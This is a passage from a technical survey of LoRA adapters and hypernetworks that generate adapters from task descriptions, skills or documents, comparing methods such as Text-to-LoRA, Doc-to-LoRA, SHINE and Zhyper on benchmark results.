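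Rank and data size don't explain the extra forgetting. In the smaller Brazilian experiment, LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning but lost 6.0 points on the other benchmarks, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning.

Task order matters when one adapter learns several tasks in a row. Pandey's main result comes from a single order, although smaller experiments with other orders also favoured LoRA. When Pandey added two more tasks, LoRA's average forgetting rose from 0.6 to 5.6 points, and accuracy on the paraphrase task fell by about 37 points. In that task's validation set, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would fall from 68% to 32%. That 36-point drop is almost the same as the observed one, which is further evidence that the adapter had learned little about paraphrases.

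If each task has its own adapter, the order of training doesn't matter, because training a new adapter doesn't change the others. Removing an adapter restores the base model exactly. But the base model's other abilities can still suffer while an adapter is active, which is the kind of forgetting found in the Brazilian study. Those abilities include safety behaviour learned in training, which a later section covers.

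Two remedies act during training. Abonizio and colleagues mixed general web text into full fine-tuning in equal parts. With the smaller set of documents, this reduced the loss on other benchmarks from 1.9 to 1.4 points, but with the larger set it made almost no difference and lowered accuracy on open questions from 86.3% to 80.0%. Sliwa and colleagues instead penalise changes to the adapter weights that matter most for earlier abilities. They minimise

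L(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

where L is the loss on the new task, wᵢ⁰ is the starting value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the loss on general data is to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They report a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they adapted a Llama model to mathematics.

Few comparisons control for all of this. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on adapter methods. Only seven clearly documented trying at least three learning rates for each method and choosing among them on separate validation data, and only nine documented repeated runs of both methods being compared. He and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 LoRA variants and found that the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. With good settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

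### Data and time for each adapter

An adapter still needs its own training data. Li and colleagues used 20,000 examples for each language task, Alderete and colleagues used 29,095 prompts, and the Brazilian study used 70 million tokens of synthetic text. None of these experiments tested how little data would be enough, but they all used far more than the five or 25 labelled images that MAML and CNAPs use to adapt.

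Training on more data from one source also doesn't prepare a model for data from another. Alderete and colleagues trained safety classifiers that wrongly flagged between 27% and 66% of benign prompts that look harmful. A model 20 times as large, given only instructions in its prompt and no task-specific training, flagged 2% to 3%. Nearly all the trained classifiers were more accurate than the larger model on prompts like those in their training data. The problem affected both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

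Training time depends mainly on the size of the model. In one of Pandey's set-ups, three passes through the training data took around 36 seconds and used less than 0.5 GB of memory. At the speed Hu and colleagues measured for GPT-3 on the GPUs of the time, training on a million tokens would take about 6.4 GPU-hours. A proper search for the learning rate multiplies the training time. Alderete and colleagues tried six rates five times each, so they did 30 training runs before the final one.

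Switching to a trained adapter is quick, but each task requires training a separate one. Some hypernetworks, covered in the next section, avoid this training by generating the adapter's weights directly.

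## Generating modules from a task description

A hypernetwork can generate an adapter from only a written description of the task. It outputs weight changes H(c; φ), where c is the description and φ the hypernetwork's own parameters. After developers meta-train the hypernetwork on many tasks, adapting to a new task takes no gradient steps, as with CNAPs, but unlike CNAPs it doesn't require labelled examples from the user.

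A hypernetwork that output full weight matrices would be enormous, because its last layer needs a weight connecting each of its inputs to each number it outputs. With 512 inputs, that layer would need about 8.6 billion weights to produce one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, more than Mistral-7B has in total. It would need only about 34 million to produce a rank-8 LoRA adapter for the same matrix.

Generating modules from a task description is an older idea than current language models. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) generated bottleneck adapters from written instructions. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) generated LoRA weights from a list of a dialect's features instead of free text. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) also generated adapters from written instructions, using LoRA adapters trained on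 groups of tasks as references.

### How Text-to-LoRA works

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, generated adapters for Mistral-7B from descriptions of a sentence or two. (Some of the same researchers later built Doc-to-LoRA.) The method has four steps:

1. A frozen text-embedding model converts the description into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a trained layer compresses this to 64.
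2. The hypernetwork appends 32 trained numbers that identify one of Mistral's 32 layers and 32 that identify the query or value matrix.
3. A few small trained layers process these 128 numbers, and an output layer produces the matrices A and B of a rank-8 adapter.
4. The hypernetwork does this for all 64 combinations of layer and matrix in one batch, which gives the complete adapter of 3.4 million weights.

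Step 2 lets one hypernetwork serve the whole model. Without the layer numbers, every layer would receive the same update.

The largest version outputs A and B together and has 55 million trained parameters, nearly all of them in the output layer. The medium version has 34 million parameters and outputs either A or B, depending on an extra input. The smallest has 5 million and outputs one row of A or one column of B at a time.

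### Copying adapters or training end to end

Charakorn and colleagues tried two ways of training the hypernetwork. In the first, they trained an ordinary LoRA adapter for each task and then trained H to copy its numbers:

minimise the average over tasks i of |ΔWᵢ − H(cᵢ; φ)|

where ΔWᵢ stands for the A and B matrices of the existing adapter. This training doesn't need to run the language model at all, so it takes little memory.

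The second scheme has no target adapters. Each step takes a training question x with its answer y, picks one description c of that task, generates an adapter, and measures how well the adapted model predicts the answer:

minimise the average of ℓ(f(x; θ + H(c; φ)), y)

The gradient passes back through the frozen language model into H. The training data were 479 tasks from the public Super-Natural Instructions collection, each with 128 descriptions written by GPT-4o mini.

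Copying works well for tasks in the training set. A hypernetwork trained to copy adapters for nine benchmarks produced versions that averaged between 73.0% and 73.5%, compared with 73.3% for the originals. But on ten benchmarks outside the training set, the copying scheme averaged 61.8% and the end-to-end scheme 66.3%, after about ten hours of training each. Mistral scored 61.0% with three examples in its prompt, so a copying hypernetwork has almost no advantage over prompting on a new task.

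To generalise, H has to learn that similar descriptions call for similar weights, but the adapters it copies don't follow this pattern. Charakorn and colleagues compared 479 trained adapters with those for three benchmarks and found that the correlation between similarity of description and similarity of weights was within 0.01 of zero. Adapters whose descriptions were closer to a benchmark's did tend to work better on it (correlations of 0.14 to 0.27), so they had learned related skills but stored them in unrelated weights.

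One reason is that different matrices can have the same product. Reversing the sign of every number in both A and B leaves BA unchanged. Suppose two similar tasks have adapters that differ only in this way. A hypernetwork that has to match both from nearly the same description can output values anywhere between theirs, including all zeros, which would make the adapter do nothing.

This can't be the whole explanation. The products BA showed some of the expected pattern, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.38, but training H to copy the products instead of the separate matrices didn't improve its results on new tasks. Separate training runs can also solve similar tasks in different ways. End-to-end training avoids both problems because any adapter that gives the right answers will do, so H can produce similar adapters for similar tasks. It also uses every training question, while copying provides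 only one target per task.

### How much the description adds

The ten test benchmarks cover science questions, common sense, reading, school mathematics and short Python programs. The table gives average scores for Mistral-7B, with the largest end-to-end version of Text-to-LoRA. The second column leaves out mathematics and one of the two programming tests.

| Method | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
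|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| Three examples in the prompt | 61.0% | 66.5% |
| One adapter trained on all tasks | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| Separate adapter trained for each benchmark | – | 75.8% |

The single shared adapter, which has the same weights for every task, gains 10.5 points over the unadapted model, and Text-to-LoRA adds only 1.4 more. So the shared adapter achieves nearly 90% of Text-to-LoRA's total improvement without using a task description.

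Some of that shared improvement probably comes from answering in the expected format. On a test with two options per question, unadapted Mistral scored 45.0%, which is worse than guessing. Most of the training tasks and most of the benchmarks consist of questions with a fixed set of answers, and training any adapter on such questions teaches the model to pick one of the answers. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks resemble training tasks.

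More than half of the 1.4-point average gain comes from one science benchmark, where Text-to-LoRA scored 75.5% and the shared adapter 68.0%. The shared adapter scored slightly higher on three of the ten benchmarks, including mathematics. Text-to-LoRA's hypernetwork also had 16 times as many trained parameters as the shared adapter, and its score is the best of several runs.

However, the description probably helps a little, because Text-to-LoRA's lead over the shared adapter recurs across models. On Llama-3.1-8B, Text-to-LoRA averaged 76.9%, the shared adapter 76.5%, and the base model with the description in its prompt 75.9%. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, Text-to-LoRA averaged 66.4% and the shared adapter 65.2%. In *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) retrained both methods on Mistral and found 66.7% for Text-to-LoRA and 65.4% for the shared adapter. Their statistical test found no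 significant difference between the two, but a test based on rankings across ten benchmarks would easily miss a difference of one point.

Text-to-LoRA came within two points of the separately trained adapters, but this comparison understates the advantage of separate training. The separate adapters scored far higher on a sentence-completion benchmark (92.6% to 66.5%) but far lower on one about everyday physical tasks (69.9% to 82.1%), where they did worse than the unadapted model. Charakorn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When Abdalla and colleagues trained separate adapters again, they reached 86.1% on the physical-tasks benchmark. In their runs, separate adapters averaged 75.9% across eight benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for Text-to-LoRA. A developer who has training data for the task should still expect better results from using it.

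Generated adapters also save computation. Charakorn and colleagues estimate that answering one question takes 0.86 trillion operations with Text-to-LoRA, including generating the adapter, and 4.18 trillion with three examples in the prompt. The savings are smaller if a server processes the examples once and keeps the result in memory, or if the prompt contains a task description, which is much shorter than three examples. With a 48-token description in the prompt, the same formula gives about 1.45 trillion operations.

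### Programming, the least familiar test

Two of the benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, consist of short Python programming problems. Charakorn and colleagues state that no training task involved generating code, although some of the tasks they list convert questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Programming is therefore the best available, though imperfect, test of Text-to-LoRA on an unfamiliar kind of task.

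| Method | MBPP, Mistral | HumanEval, Mistral | MBPP, Llama | HumanEval, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.1% | 37.2% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| One adapter trained on all tasks | 48.1% | 39.6% | 69.4% | 63.4% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 51.9% | 39.2% | 69.9% | 64.6% |

The MBPP result on Mistral is close to the 52.1% scored by an adapter trained on MBPP itself, but the shared adapter achieved more than half of the same gain with no description. The score was also unstable. In four runs of the largest version with different numbers of training tasks, it was 51.7%, 45.7%, 52.1% and 51.9%. The smallest version scored 41.2%, below the unadapted model.

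HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Text-to-LoRA's two-point gain on Mistral and its loss on Llama each amount to about three problems. It also lost 2.4 points on Gemma. These differences could be noise, and they provide no evidence that a description of programming produces an adapter that helps with programming in general.

### When the description is wrong

Charakorn and colleagues tested the copying version with wrong descriptions, after training it to reproduce adapters for nine of the benchmarks. The averages below cover those nine benchmarks and all three hypernetwork sizes.

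| Description given to the hypernetwork | Average score |
|---|---|
| Right task, wording used in training | 73.3% |
| Right task, new wording | 72.2% |
| Random strings | 63.5% |
| No adapter | 57.8% |
| Description of a different task | 51.4% |

The paper reports 55.8% as the unadapted model's average on these nine benchmarks, but that figure is the model's average on all ten. Its individual scores on the nine average 57.8%.

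Rewording the task description barely affected performance, but a description of a different task left the model 6.4 points worse than with no adapter. The hypernetwork had learned to reproduce the nine adapters almost exactly, so this result mostly shows how much the wrong adapter hurts performance, such as using one for yes-or-no questions when the task is mathematics.

Random strings hurt performance less, perhaps because they didn't clearly indicate any one task, and the resulting adapter kept behaviors that help on several benchmarks, such as giving short answers. With random strings, the large and medium versions scored about 68%, but the smallest scored 53.9%, which is below the unadapted model.

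The experiment didn't test how the end-to-end version responds to a wrong description. If most of what that version adds is the same for every task, a wrong description should reduce performance less. The experiment also didn't cover vague descriptions, which users are more likely to write than descriptions of the wrong task. The paper gives one example, where "solve this task please" produced an adapter that still got an arithmetic problem wrong, while two fuller descriptions led to the right answer.

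The test descriptions were probably better than what most users would write. GPT-4o mini wrote them after reading five sample questions and answers at a time, so the hypernetwork indirectly benefited from labelled examples. Training it on the less consistent descriptions that volunteers wrote for the original task collection lowered the average from 67.7% to 66.5%.

### Smaller generators

Zhyper, the method that Abdalla and colleagues proposed, trains one pair of matrices A and B for each adapted weight matrix and shares them across all tasks. The hypernetwork outputs only a short vector z that rescales the connection between them:

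ΔW = B diag(z) A

At rank 8, z has eight numbers, so a whole adapter for Mistral requires generating 512 numbers instead of 3.4 million. This resembles FiLM's scaling, but applied inside an adapter. Changing the description can amplify, suppress or reverse each of the eight patterns that A detects, but can't add new ones.

Zhyper averaged 65.9% on the ten benchmarks, within a point of the retrained Text-to-LoRA and half a point above the shared adapter. Abdalla and colleagues emphasise that Zhyper has 4.2 million trained parameters, 26 times fewer than the 110 million in Text-to-LoRA at rank 16. But at rank 8, Text-to-LoRA has 55 million parameters and scored slightly higher, so the fair ratio is 13. The smallest version of Text-to-LoRA, with 5 million parameters, also scored 65.9% in the original experiments.

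A second test suggests that descriptions help more when the right answer depends on the context. Abdalla and colleagues trained a model on questions and popular replies from Reddit forums about particular countries, then tested it on multiple-choice questions about customs around the world.

| Method | Countries in training | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.6% | 53.9% |
| Prompt asking for the country's perspective | 64.3% | 63.9% |
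| One adapter trained on all countries | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 65.9% | 63.6% |
| Zhyper | 70.2% | 67.8% |

On other countries, Zhyper beat the shared adapter by about three points, a larger lead than any method had in the ten-benchmark test. Text-to-LoRA was given the same kind of descriptions but did slightly worse than the shared adapter, so the lead seems to depend on Zhyper's design. Zhyper may have overfitted less to the noisy Reddit data because it has so few parameters per country. For countries in the training data, a plain label worked as well as a description (70.3%), so the text is useful mainly for new countries.

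### One adapter per input

A hypernetwork can also take the question itself as input, so the user doesn't have to describe the task. An earlier method of this kind, Hyperdecoders, averaged 67.3% in Charakorn and colleagues' tests, almost the same as Text-to-LoRA.

*MoEGen* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the size of such a generator by building adapters from eight trained codes of 32 numbers each. For every adapted weight matrix, a small network takes an embedding of the question and selects two codes. A shared hypernetwork expands each code into a version of the matrix A, and the method mixes the two versions, weighting each by how well it matches the question. The matrix B is the same for every question.

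On eight common-sense benchmarks with LLaMA-3-8B, MoEGen averaged 87.9%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary LoRA and 86.8% for the best alternative. It also had the highest average on two other base models. However, Zeng and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same eight benchmarks, so the results show that varying the adapter by question can help on familiar tasks, but not whether it helps on unfamiliar ones. Part of the lead over LoRA may also come from tuning, since He and colleagues found in a large comparison that well-tuned LoRA matched most of its variants.

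*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) likewise generates a new LoRA update for each query from the query alone. This removes the risk of a wrong description, but a server can't merge the adapter into the base weights and reuse it, because the next query needs a different one. Charakorn and colleagues add that users can no longer steer the model by rewording the description.

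### Skills and feedback for agents

Language-model agents, which act in several steps and use tools, often follow written skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of job. The skill text is normally included in the prompt at every step. *LatentSkill* (2026) instead converts each skill into a LoRA adapter once, and the agent then works without the text. Its hypernetwork first learned to reproduce and complete about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, with the information passing only through the generated adapter. It then trained on 737 records of a stronger model completing tasks successfully, covering eight skills.

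The table gives success rates with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household jobs such as heating or cleaning an object and putting it away.

| Method | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9% | 56.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, skill also in the prompt | 53.6% | 51.5% |
| Separate adapter trained for each skill | 45.7% | 50.0% |
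| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| LatentSkill | 74.3% | 69.4% |

The skill documents are a likely reason for LatentSkill's lead, since all the trained methods used the same 737 records or the relevant part of them. SHINE, an earlier hypernetwork with the same architecture, reached 59.3% and 61.2% after training on the same records. LatentSkill also processed about 64% fewer input tokens per step than an agent with the skill in its prompt.

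The "new scenes" involve the same six types of job, so they don't test unfamiliar skills. The experiments also assume the system has already selected the right skill. A real agent has to choose one, and the test with wrong descriptions suggests that a bad choice could leave it worse off than having no skill.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, let the description change after a failure. For each job, their method runs the following loop:

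1. The hypernetwork converts the agent's general instructions and a few examples into an adapter.
2. The agent attempts the job with this adapter. If it succeeds, the loop ends.
3. If it fails, a supervisor model reads the record of the attempt and writes feedback, which includes a diagnosis and a reusable skill. The supervisor can be the agent's own base model or a stronger one.
4. The hypernetwork generates a new adapter from the original instructions plus the most recent feedback. This replaces the old adapter, and the agent tries again.

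To train the hypernetwork, Wen and colleagues collected successful attempts by an agent that had the feedback in its prompt. They then moved the feedback from the prompt to the hypernetwork and trained the hypernetwork so that the adapted agent would take the same actions.

With the small model Qwen3-4B, the method's success rate was higher than Reflexion's by 13.9 points on ALFWorld and 18.2 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It was higher than a standard reinforcement-learning method's by 8.7 and 4.8 points, respectively. Reflexion, which keeps the feedback in the prompt, is the closer comparison because it also retries after feedback. But it has no trained hypernetwork, so some of the lead could come from the extra training on successful attempts.

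Every new adapter starts from the unchanged base model, so bad feedback doesn't permanently damage the weights. It stops having any effect once newer feedback pushes it out of the memory. But the loop needs a reliable signal that an attempt has failed, which a simulator provides automatically, and a task that the agent can safely retry.

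## Generating modules from a document

A contract or product manual can contain thousands of facts, far more than a task description. Keeping the document in the prompt is inefficient when there are many questions, and training an adapter on it takes minutes or hours. Doc-to-LoRA generates the adapter in under a second. It was trained to imitate context distillation, a slower technique.

### Context distillation

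Context distillation trains a model without a document to answer as it would with the document in its prompt. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has the document c in its prompt and the student does not. For each question x, the teacher writes an answer y, and gradient descent changes the student's parameters θ_c so as to minimise

KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ_c) )

averaged over many questions. The student starts out identical to the teacher, and usually only a LoRA adapter changes. Nobody has to label anything, because a language model can write the questions and the teacher answers them.

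A student trained on a single question may learn little from the document beyond that answer, but each extra question adds time. Charakorn and colleagues measured this tradeoff on 100 passages from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short Wikipedia passages. With 20 generated questions per passage, the student reached 51% of the score that the base model achieved by reading the passage, and each passage took 129 seconds. With 100 questions, it reached 65%, but each passage took over ten minutes.

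### How Doc-to-LoRA does it in one pass

Doc-to-LoRA trains a hypernetwork H on the same objective across many documents, replacing θ_c with θ + H(c). Given a new document, it works as follows:

1. The frozen base model reads the document, and the system records each token's activations at every layer.
2. For each layer, eight trained query vectors attend to these activations. Each query collects a weighted mixture of the document's tokens, so the result is eight vectors however long the document is.
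3. An output layer turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B. Together they form a rank-8 adapter for the last matrix in that layer's feed-forward part.
4. If the document is long, the system splits it into chunks, generates an adapter for each, and joins them along the rank dimension.

With K chunks, the joined matrices multiply out to

[B₁ … B_K] [A₁; …; A_K] = B₁A₁ + … + B_K A_K

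so the combined adapter has rank 8K, and its effect on the weights is the sum of the chunks' separate effects. The hypernetwork processes each chunk on its own, so it can't connect a fact in one chunk with a fact in another.

The main version has 309 million trained parameters and adapts Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Its training data came from about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages with ten generated questions each. Meta-training took about five days on eight GPUs, and a different base model requires a new hypernetwork. Distilling one long document on 25 generated questions took 465 seconds on one GPU of the same type. At that rate, meta-training uses as much GPU time as distilling about 7,400 documents, not counting the compute needed to generate its training data.

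### Finding one number in a long text

To test retrieval, Charakorn and colleagues hid a sentence giving a four-digit "magic number" in distracting text. They had trained the hypernetwork on texts of at most 256 tokens, split into at most eight chunks. Retrieval was still nearly perfect at 40,000 tokens in 40 chunks, five times the length of Gemma's context window, and accuracy declined gradually on longer texts.

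Charakorn and colleagues tested whether a hypernetwork could find a number in a long text. They trained a separate, simplified hypernetwork for this test and used the same question in training and testing, so it could learn to output almost nothing for chunks that didn't contain the number. The result therefore shows that the hypernetwork can find a fact in a long text, but not that the adapter retains the rest of the text.

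### Question answering, and what is lost

On short passages, the Doc-to-LoRA adapter kept 81% of the base model's reading score on SQuAD, 91% on ROPES (applying a described cause to a new situation) and 66% on DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage). Raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 16 increased the SQuAD figure to 90%, so limited capacity caused part of the loss.

Charakorn and colleagues also tested documents of up to 32,000 tokens, although the longest training text had 2,344. The table gives scores relative to the base model's score when the document is in its prompt.

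| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question | 0.901 | 1.041 | 0.945 | 40–42 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.857 | 0.481 | 0.534 | 0.2 s |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 0.528 | 0.480 | 410–465 s |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 0.704 | 0.419 | 0.446 | 73–87 s |

The first row is an upper limit rather than a usable method, because the teacher has to read the document and answer the test question before the student can learn. Compared with distillation on 25 generated questions, Doc-to-LoRA was about 2,000 times as fast and more accurate on two of the three benchmarks.

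Doc-to-LoRA's 0.857 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, is relative to a low baseline. The base model had to read shortened documents because of its 8,000-token limit, and its word-overlap score was only 0.339 out of 1, so Doc-to-LoRA's score was about 0.29. On the other two benchmarks, Doc-to-LoRA scored about half as high as the base model did when reading the documents. With Mistral-7B as the base model, every method that stored long documents in the weights scored about the same as the model without the document. Charakorn and colleagues do not explain why.

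The adapter can also lower scores when a question is unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues generated adapters from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked SQuAD questions. Gemma scored 0.201 with that sentence in its prompt but 0.096 with the adapter. When the document was a chapter of an unrelated book, the scores were 0.175 and 0.126. Ordinary distillation did not cause this drop.

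They suggest that Doc-to-LoRA may have learned to treat every later question as being about the document, because all its training questions were. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

### SHINE

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, built a hypernetwork that adapts all the weight matrices in each layer of Qwen3-8B, a larger base model. It generates an adapter in four steps:

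1. The system adds 148 trained memory vectors to the end of the document. The base model, with an extra trained adapter of its own, processes both.
2. The memory vectors' activations at every layer form a grid, with one row per layer and one column per memory vector.
3. A small four-layer transformer passes information between layers and between memory vectors in turn.
4. The system cuts the resulting numbers directly into the matrices A and B.

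The 148 vectors of 4,096 numbers have exactly as many values in total as a rank-8 adapter for one layer, so SHINE doesn't need the very large output layer that makes other hypernetworks resource-intensive. Its third step also lets later layers influence the weights generated for earlier ones, whereas in Doc-to-LoRA the update for each layer depends only on activations from the layers before it.

SHINE was also trained differently from Doc-to-LoRA. It first learned to reproduce or complete texts from a 6-billion-token collection, with the text passing only through the generated adapter. It then trained on questions with reference answers, whereas Doc-to-LoRA learned to imitate a teacher model. The table gives word-overlap scores out of 100. The last three rows use a recurrent version of SHINE, which processes long documents chunk by chunk so that earlier chunks affect how it encodes later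 ones.

| Test | No document | SHINE | Document in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 15 questions per passage | 23.2 | 55.6 | 69.4 |
| SQuAD | 22.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD, passages joined to about 2,000 tokens | 22.0 | 37.5 | 84.9 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, long documents | 26.7 | 33.1 | 45.5 |
| MultiFieldQA, long documents | 11.7 | 22.0 | 49.7 |
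| QASPER, long documents | 14.0 | 20.1 | 42.4 |

On MS MARCO, SHINE took 0.3 seconds to generate an adapter and kept 70% of the benefit of reading the passage. An ordinary LoRA adapter trained for 29 seconds on five conversations about each passage scored only 33.0.

SHINE's advantage over putting the text in the prompt on 2WikiMultihopQA probably comes from training on short reference answers, which taught it the style that a word-overlap score rewards. Extra information can't explain the advantage, since the prompt contained the whole text. Answer style also complicates comparisons between hypernetworks. An earlier one, Generative Adapter, scored 70.3 on SQuAD, higher than SHINE. But when Charakorn and colleagues tested Generative Adapter on Mistral, its short answers contained only 64% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 84% for Doc-to-LoRA.

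SHINE kept 64% of the benefit of reading the passage on ordinary SQuAD passages, but only 25% when the passage was mixed with others in a 2,000-token text. On the three long-document tests, it kept between 21% and 34%. Liu and colleagues think the recurrent version needed more training than they were able to give it.

The "No document" column may also explain why Doc-to-LoRA looked so much better on 2WikiMultihopQA than on the other long-document benchmarks. Without the document, Qwen reached 59% of its reading score on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 24% on MultiFieldQA and 33% on QASPER. Gemma's figures may differ, but Doc-to-LoRA's relative score of 0.857 probably includes many answers that didn't depend on the document.

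### When the document contradicts the base model

Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, tested Doc-to-LoRA on short documents that contradicted well-known facts, such as one that moved the UK's capital from London to Birmingham. Gemma with the adapter correctly answered 96.7% of 245 questions about invented companies, people and treaties. It gave the document's answer to only 53.1% of 194 questions where the document contradicted something the base model had learned.

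They explain this as a contest between two margins. A language model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and outputs the highest. Let Δ_base be the base model's lead for the old answer over the new one, and Δ_adapter the amount by which the adapter shifts the balance toward the new one. The document's answer wins only if

Δ_adapter > Δ_base

Suppose London has a logit of 12 and Birmingham 5, so Δ_base is 7. If the adapter adds 4 to Birmingham and subtracts 1 from London, Δ_adapter is 5 and London still wins by 11 to 9. If the adapter's effect were 1.75 times as large, Birmingham would win by 12 to 10.25.

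According to Cheng and colleagues, Δ_adapter is about the same for every document because the hypernetwork's training texts didn't teach it to make larger changes to override well-established facts. But Δ_base grows with how often a fact appeared in pretraining. On Gemma, accuracy fell from 68% on the questions where the base model was least confident in the old answer to 16% where it was most confident. The pattern was less clear on Mistral, where accuracy stayed between 55% and 59% on 178 of the questions and fell to 19% only on the 16 where the base model was most confident.

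The first remedy, selective layer boosting, multiplies A by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where the generated matrices are largest. The second, conflict-aware internalisation, runs the question through the base model without the adapter. If the answer expresses uncertainty, the system uses the ordinary adapter, but if the answer is confident, it doubles A in the top third of layers. Neither remedy requires more training, but the extra query makes the second about 60% slower from start to finish.

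| Questions (Gemma) | Ordinary adapter | Selective boosting | Conflict-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | 96.7% | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Conflict with a less basic fact | 57.8% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
| Conflict with an established fact | 55.7% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Conflict with a very well-known fact | 46.4% | 60.9% | 71.0% |

Both remedies also worked on Mistral and Qwen, which supports the idea that the adapter contains the right information but is too weak. The Qwen result supports this less precisely than Cheng and colleagues claim. Qwen's adapters were about a quarter the size of Gemma's, and the researchers say the theory calls for a proportionally larger boost. But a factor of 3 was enough, which is only 1.7 times the factor used for Gemma.

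All the contradicting statements were fabricated, so these scores measure how often the model follows the document, not its accuracy. The same boost would also make the model more likely to follow a mistaken or malicious document.

Boosting can also further reduce accuracy on unrelated questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma scored 31.5% without an adapter, 28.0% with an ordinary adapter generated from an unrelated document, and 20.2% with the conflict-aware method. Mistral's accuracy rose slightly instead.

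Cheng and colleagues therefore added a relevance gate, which uses the adapter only if the question and the document share at least one substantial word. This brought Gemma back to 31.2% while still letting through 66 of the 69 questions about very well-known facts. The gate can miss a question about the "WHO" when the document contains only the full name, though a list of common abbreviations fixed that in a small test. It also lets through any question that shares a substantial word with the document, even if the document doesn't answer it.

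### Combining the adapter with other knowledge

A deployed model may have relevant facts in its base weights, in an adapter and in its prompt. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how SHINE handles conflicts among the three. For 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B already answered correctly, they put one false answer in the prompt and a different one in the adapter. The model followed the prompt in 57% of cases, the adapter in 27% and its base weights in 9%. Swapping the two false answers barely changed the overall proportions, so a statement's placement mattered more than its content. Putting a correction in the prompt should therefore override an outdated adapter in some cases, but not all.

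They then tested questions that require two facts from different places. Suppose the adapter contains the fact that Velmor works for Tarsin, and the prompt contains the fact that Tarsin is based in Quelb. A model asked where Velmor's employer is based could answer "Quelb" simply because it is the only location available. To rule this out, they added a second chain with another person, company and city. The table averages the results across both chains.

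| First fact | Second fact | Right answer, one chain | Right answer, two chains | Other chain's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80.1% | 81.3% | 4.8% |
| Prompt | Base model | 83.0% | 63.2% | 0.2% |
| Base model | Adapter | 3.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3% | 14.7% | 3.9% |

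The model combined a fact from its base knowledge with one from the prompt fairly well, but usually failed when either fact was in the adapter. Accuracy in the fifth row fell from 96.4% to 1.7% with two chains, so the 96.4% came almost entirely from the shortcut. When the base model supplied the first fact and the adapter the second, the model usually gave the intermediate answer ("Tarsin" in the example) instead of the final one.

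Cheng and colleagues had better results with Doc-to-LoRA. Across three base models, it correctly answered 68% to 78% of 50 questions that combined a fact from a document with one the base model knew, such as the capital of the state where an invented company is based. The benchmark has no second chain to rule out shortcuts, and it accepts any response that contains the right answer. Zheng and colleagues told the model to give only the final answer, so it couldn't write out the intermediate step. That instruction can't fully explain their worse results, because the model succeeded under it when the facts were in its base weights and prompt.

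SHINE did well on HotpotQA, which also requires several facts. Its results are consistent with these failures because one text contained all the facts, so the hypernetwork could connect them before it generated the adapter.

### Several documents in one adapter

A company that adds documents every day would soon have thousands of adapters, and loading only one isn't enough to answer a question that depends on two documents. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to merge several generated adapters into one.

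They found that adapters generated from different documents are unusually similar. The cosine similarity between two adapters, which is 1 when they change the weights in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated, averaged 0.89 for SHINE and 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA. For adapters trained by gradient descent, it was at most 0.03. Each generated adapter can therefore be thought of as a shared part S plus a part Dᵢ specific to document i. Joining N adapters along the rank dimension adds them:

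(S + D₁) + … + (S + D_N) = N·S + D₁ + … + D_N

Adding N adapters together makes their shared part (S) N times too large. If all the adapters are the same size, the similarities between them imply that the sum of five SHINE adapters is about 4.8 times as large as one SHINE adapter, and the sum of ten Doc-to-LoRA adapters is about 4.8 times as large as one Doc-to-LoRA adapter. In both cases the model's score fell to almost zero. Averaging keeps S at the right size but divides each document's own contribution by N.

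Latent Merger combines the documents at an earlier stage, before the hypernetwork decodes its internal vectors (the latents) into weights:

1. The frozen hypernetwork computes the latents for each document.
2. The system averages them.
3. A small trained transformer compares the documents' latents and computes a correction to the average.
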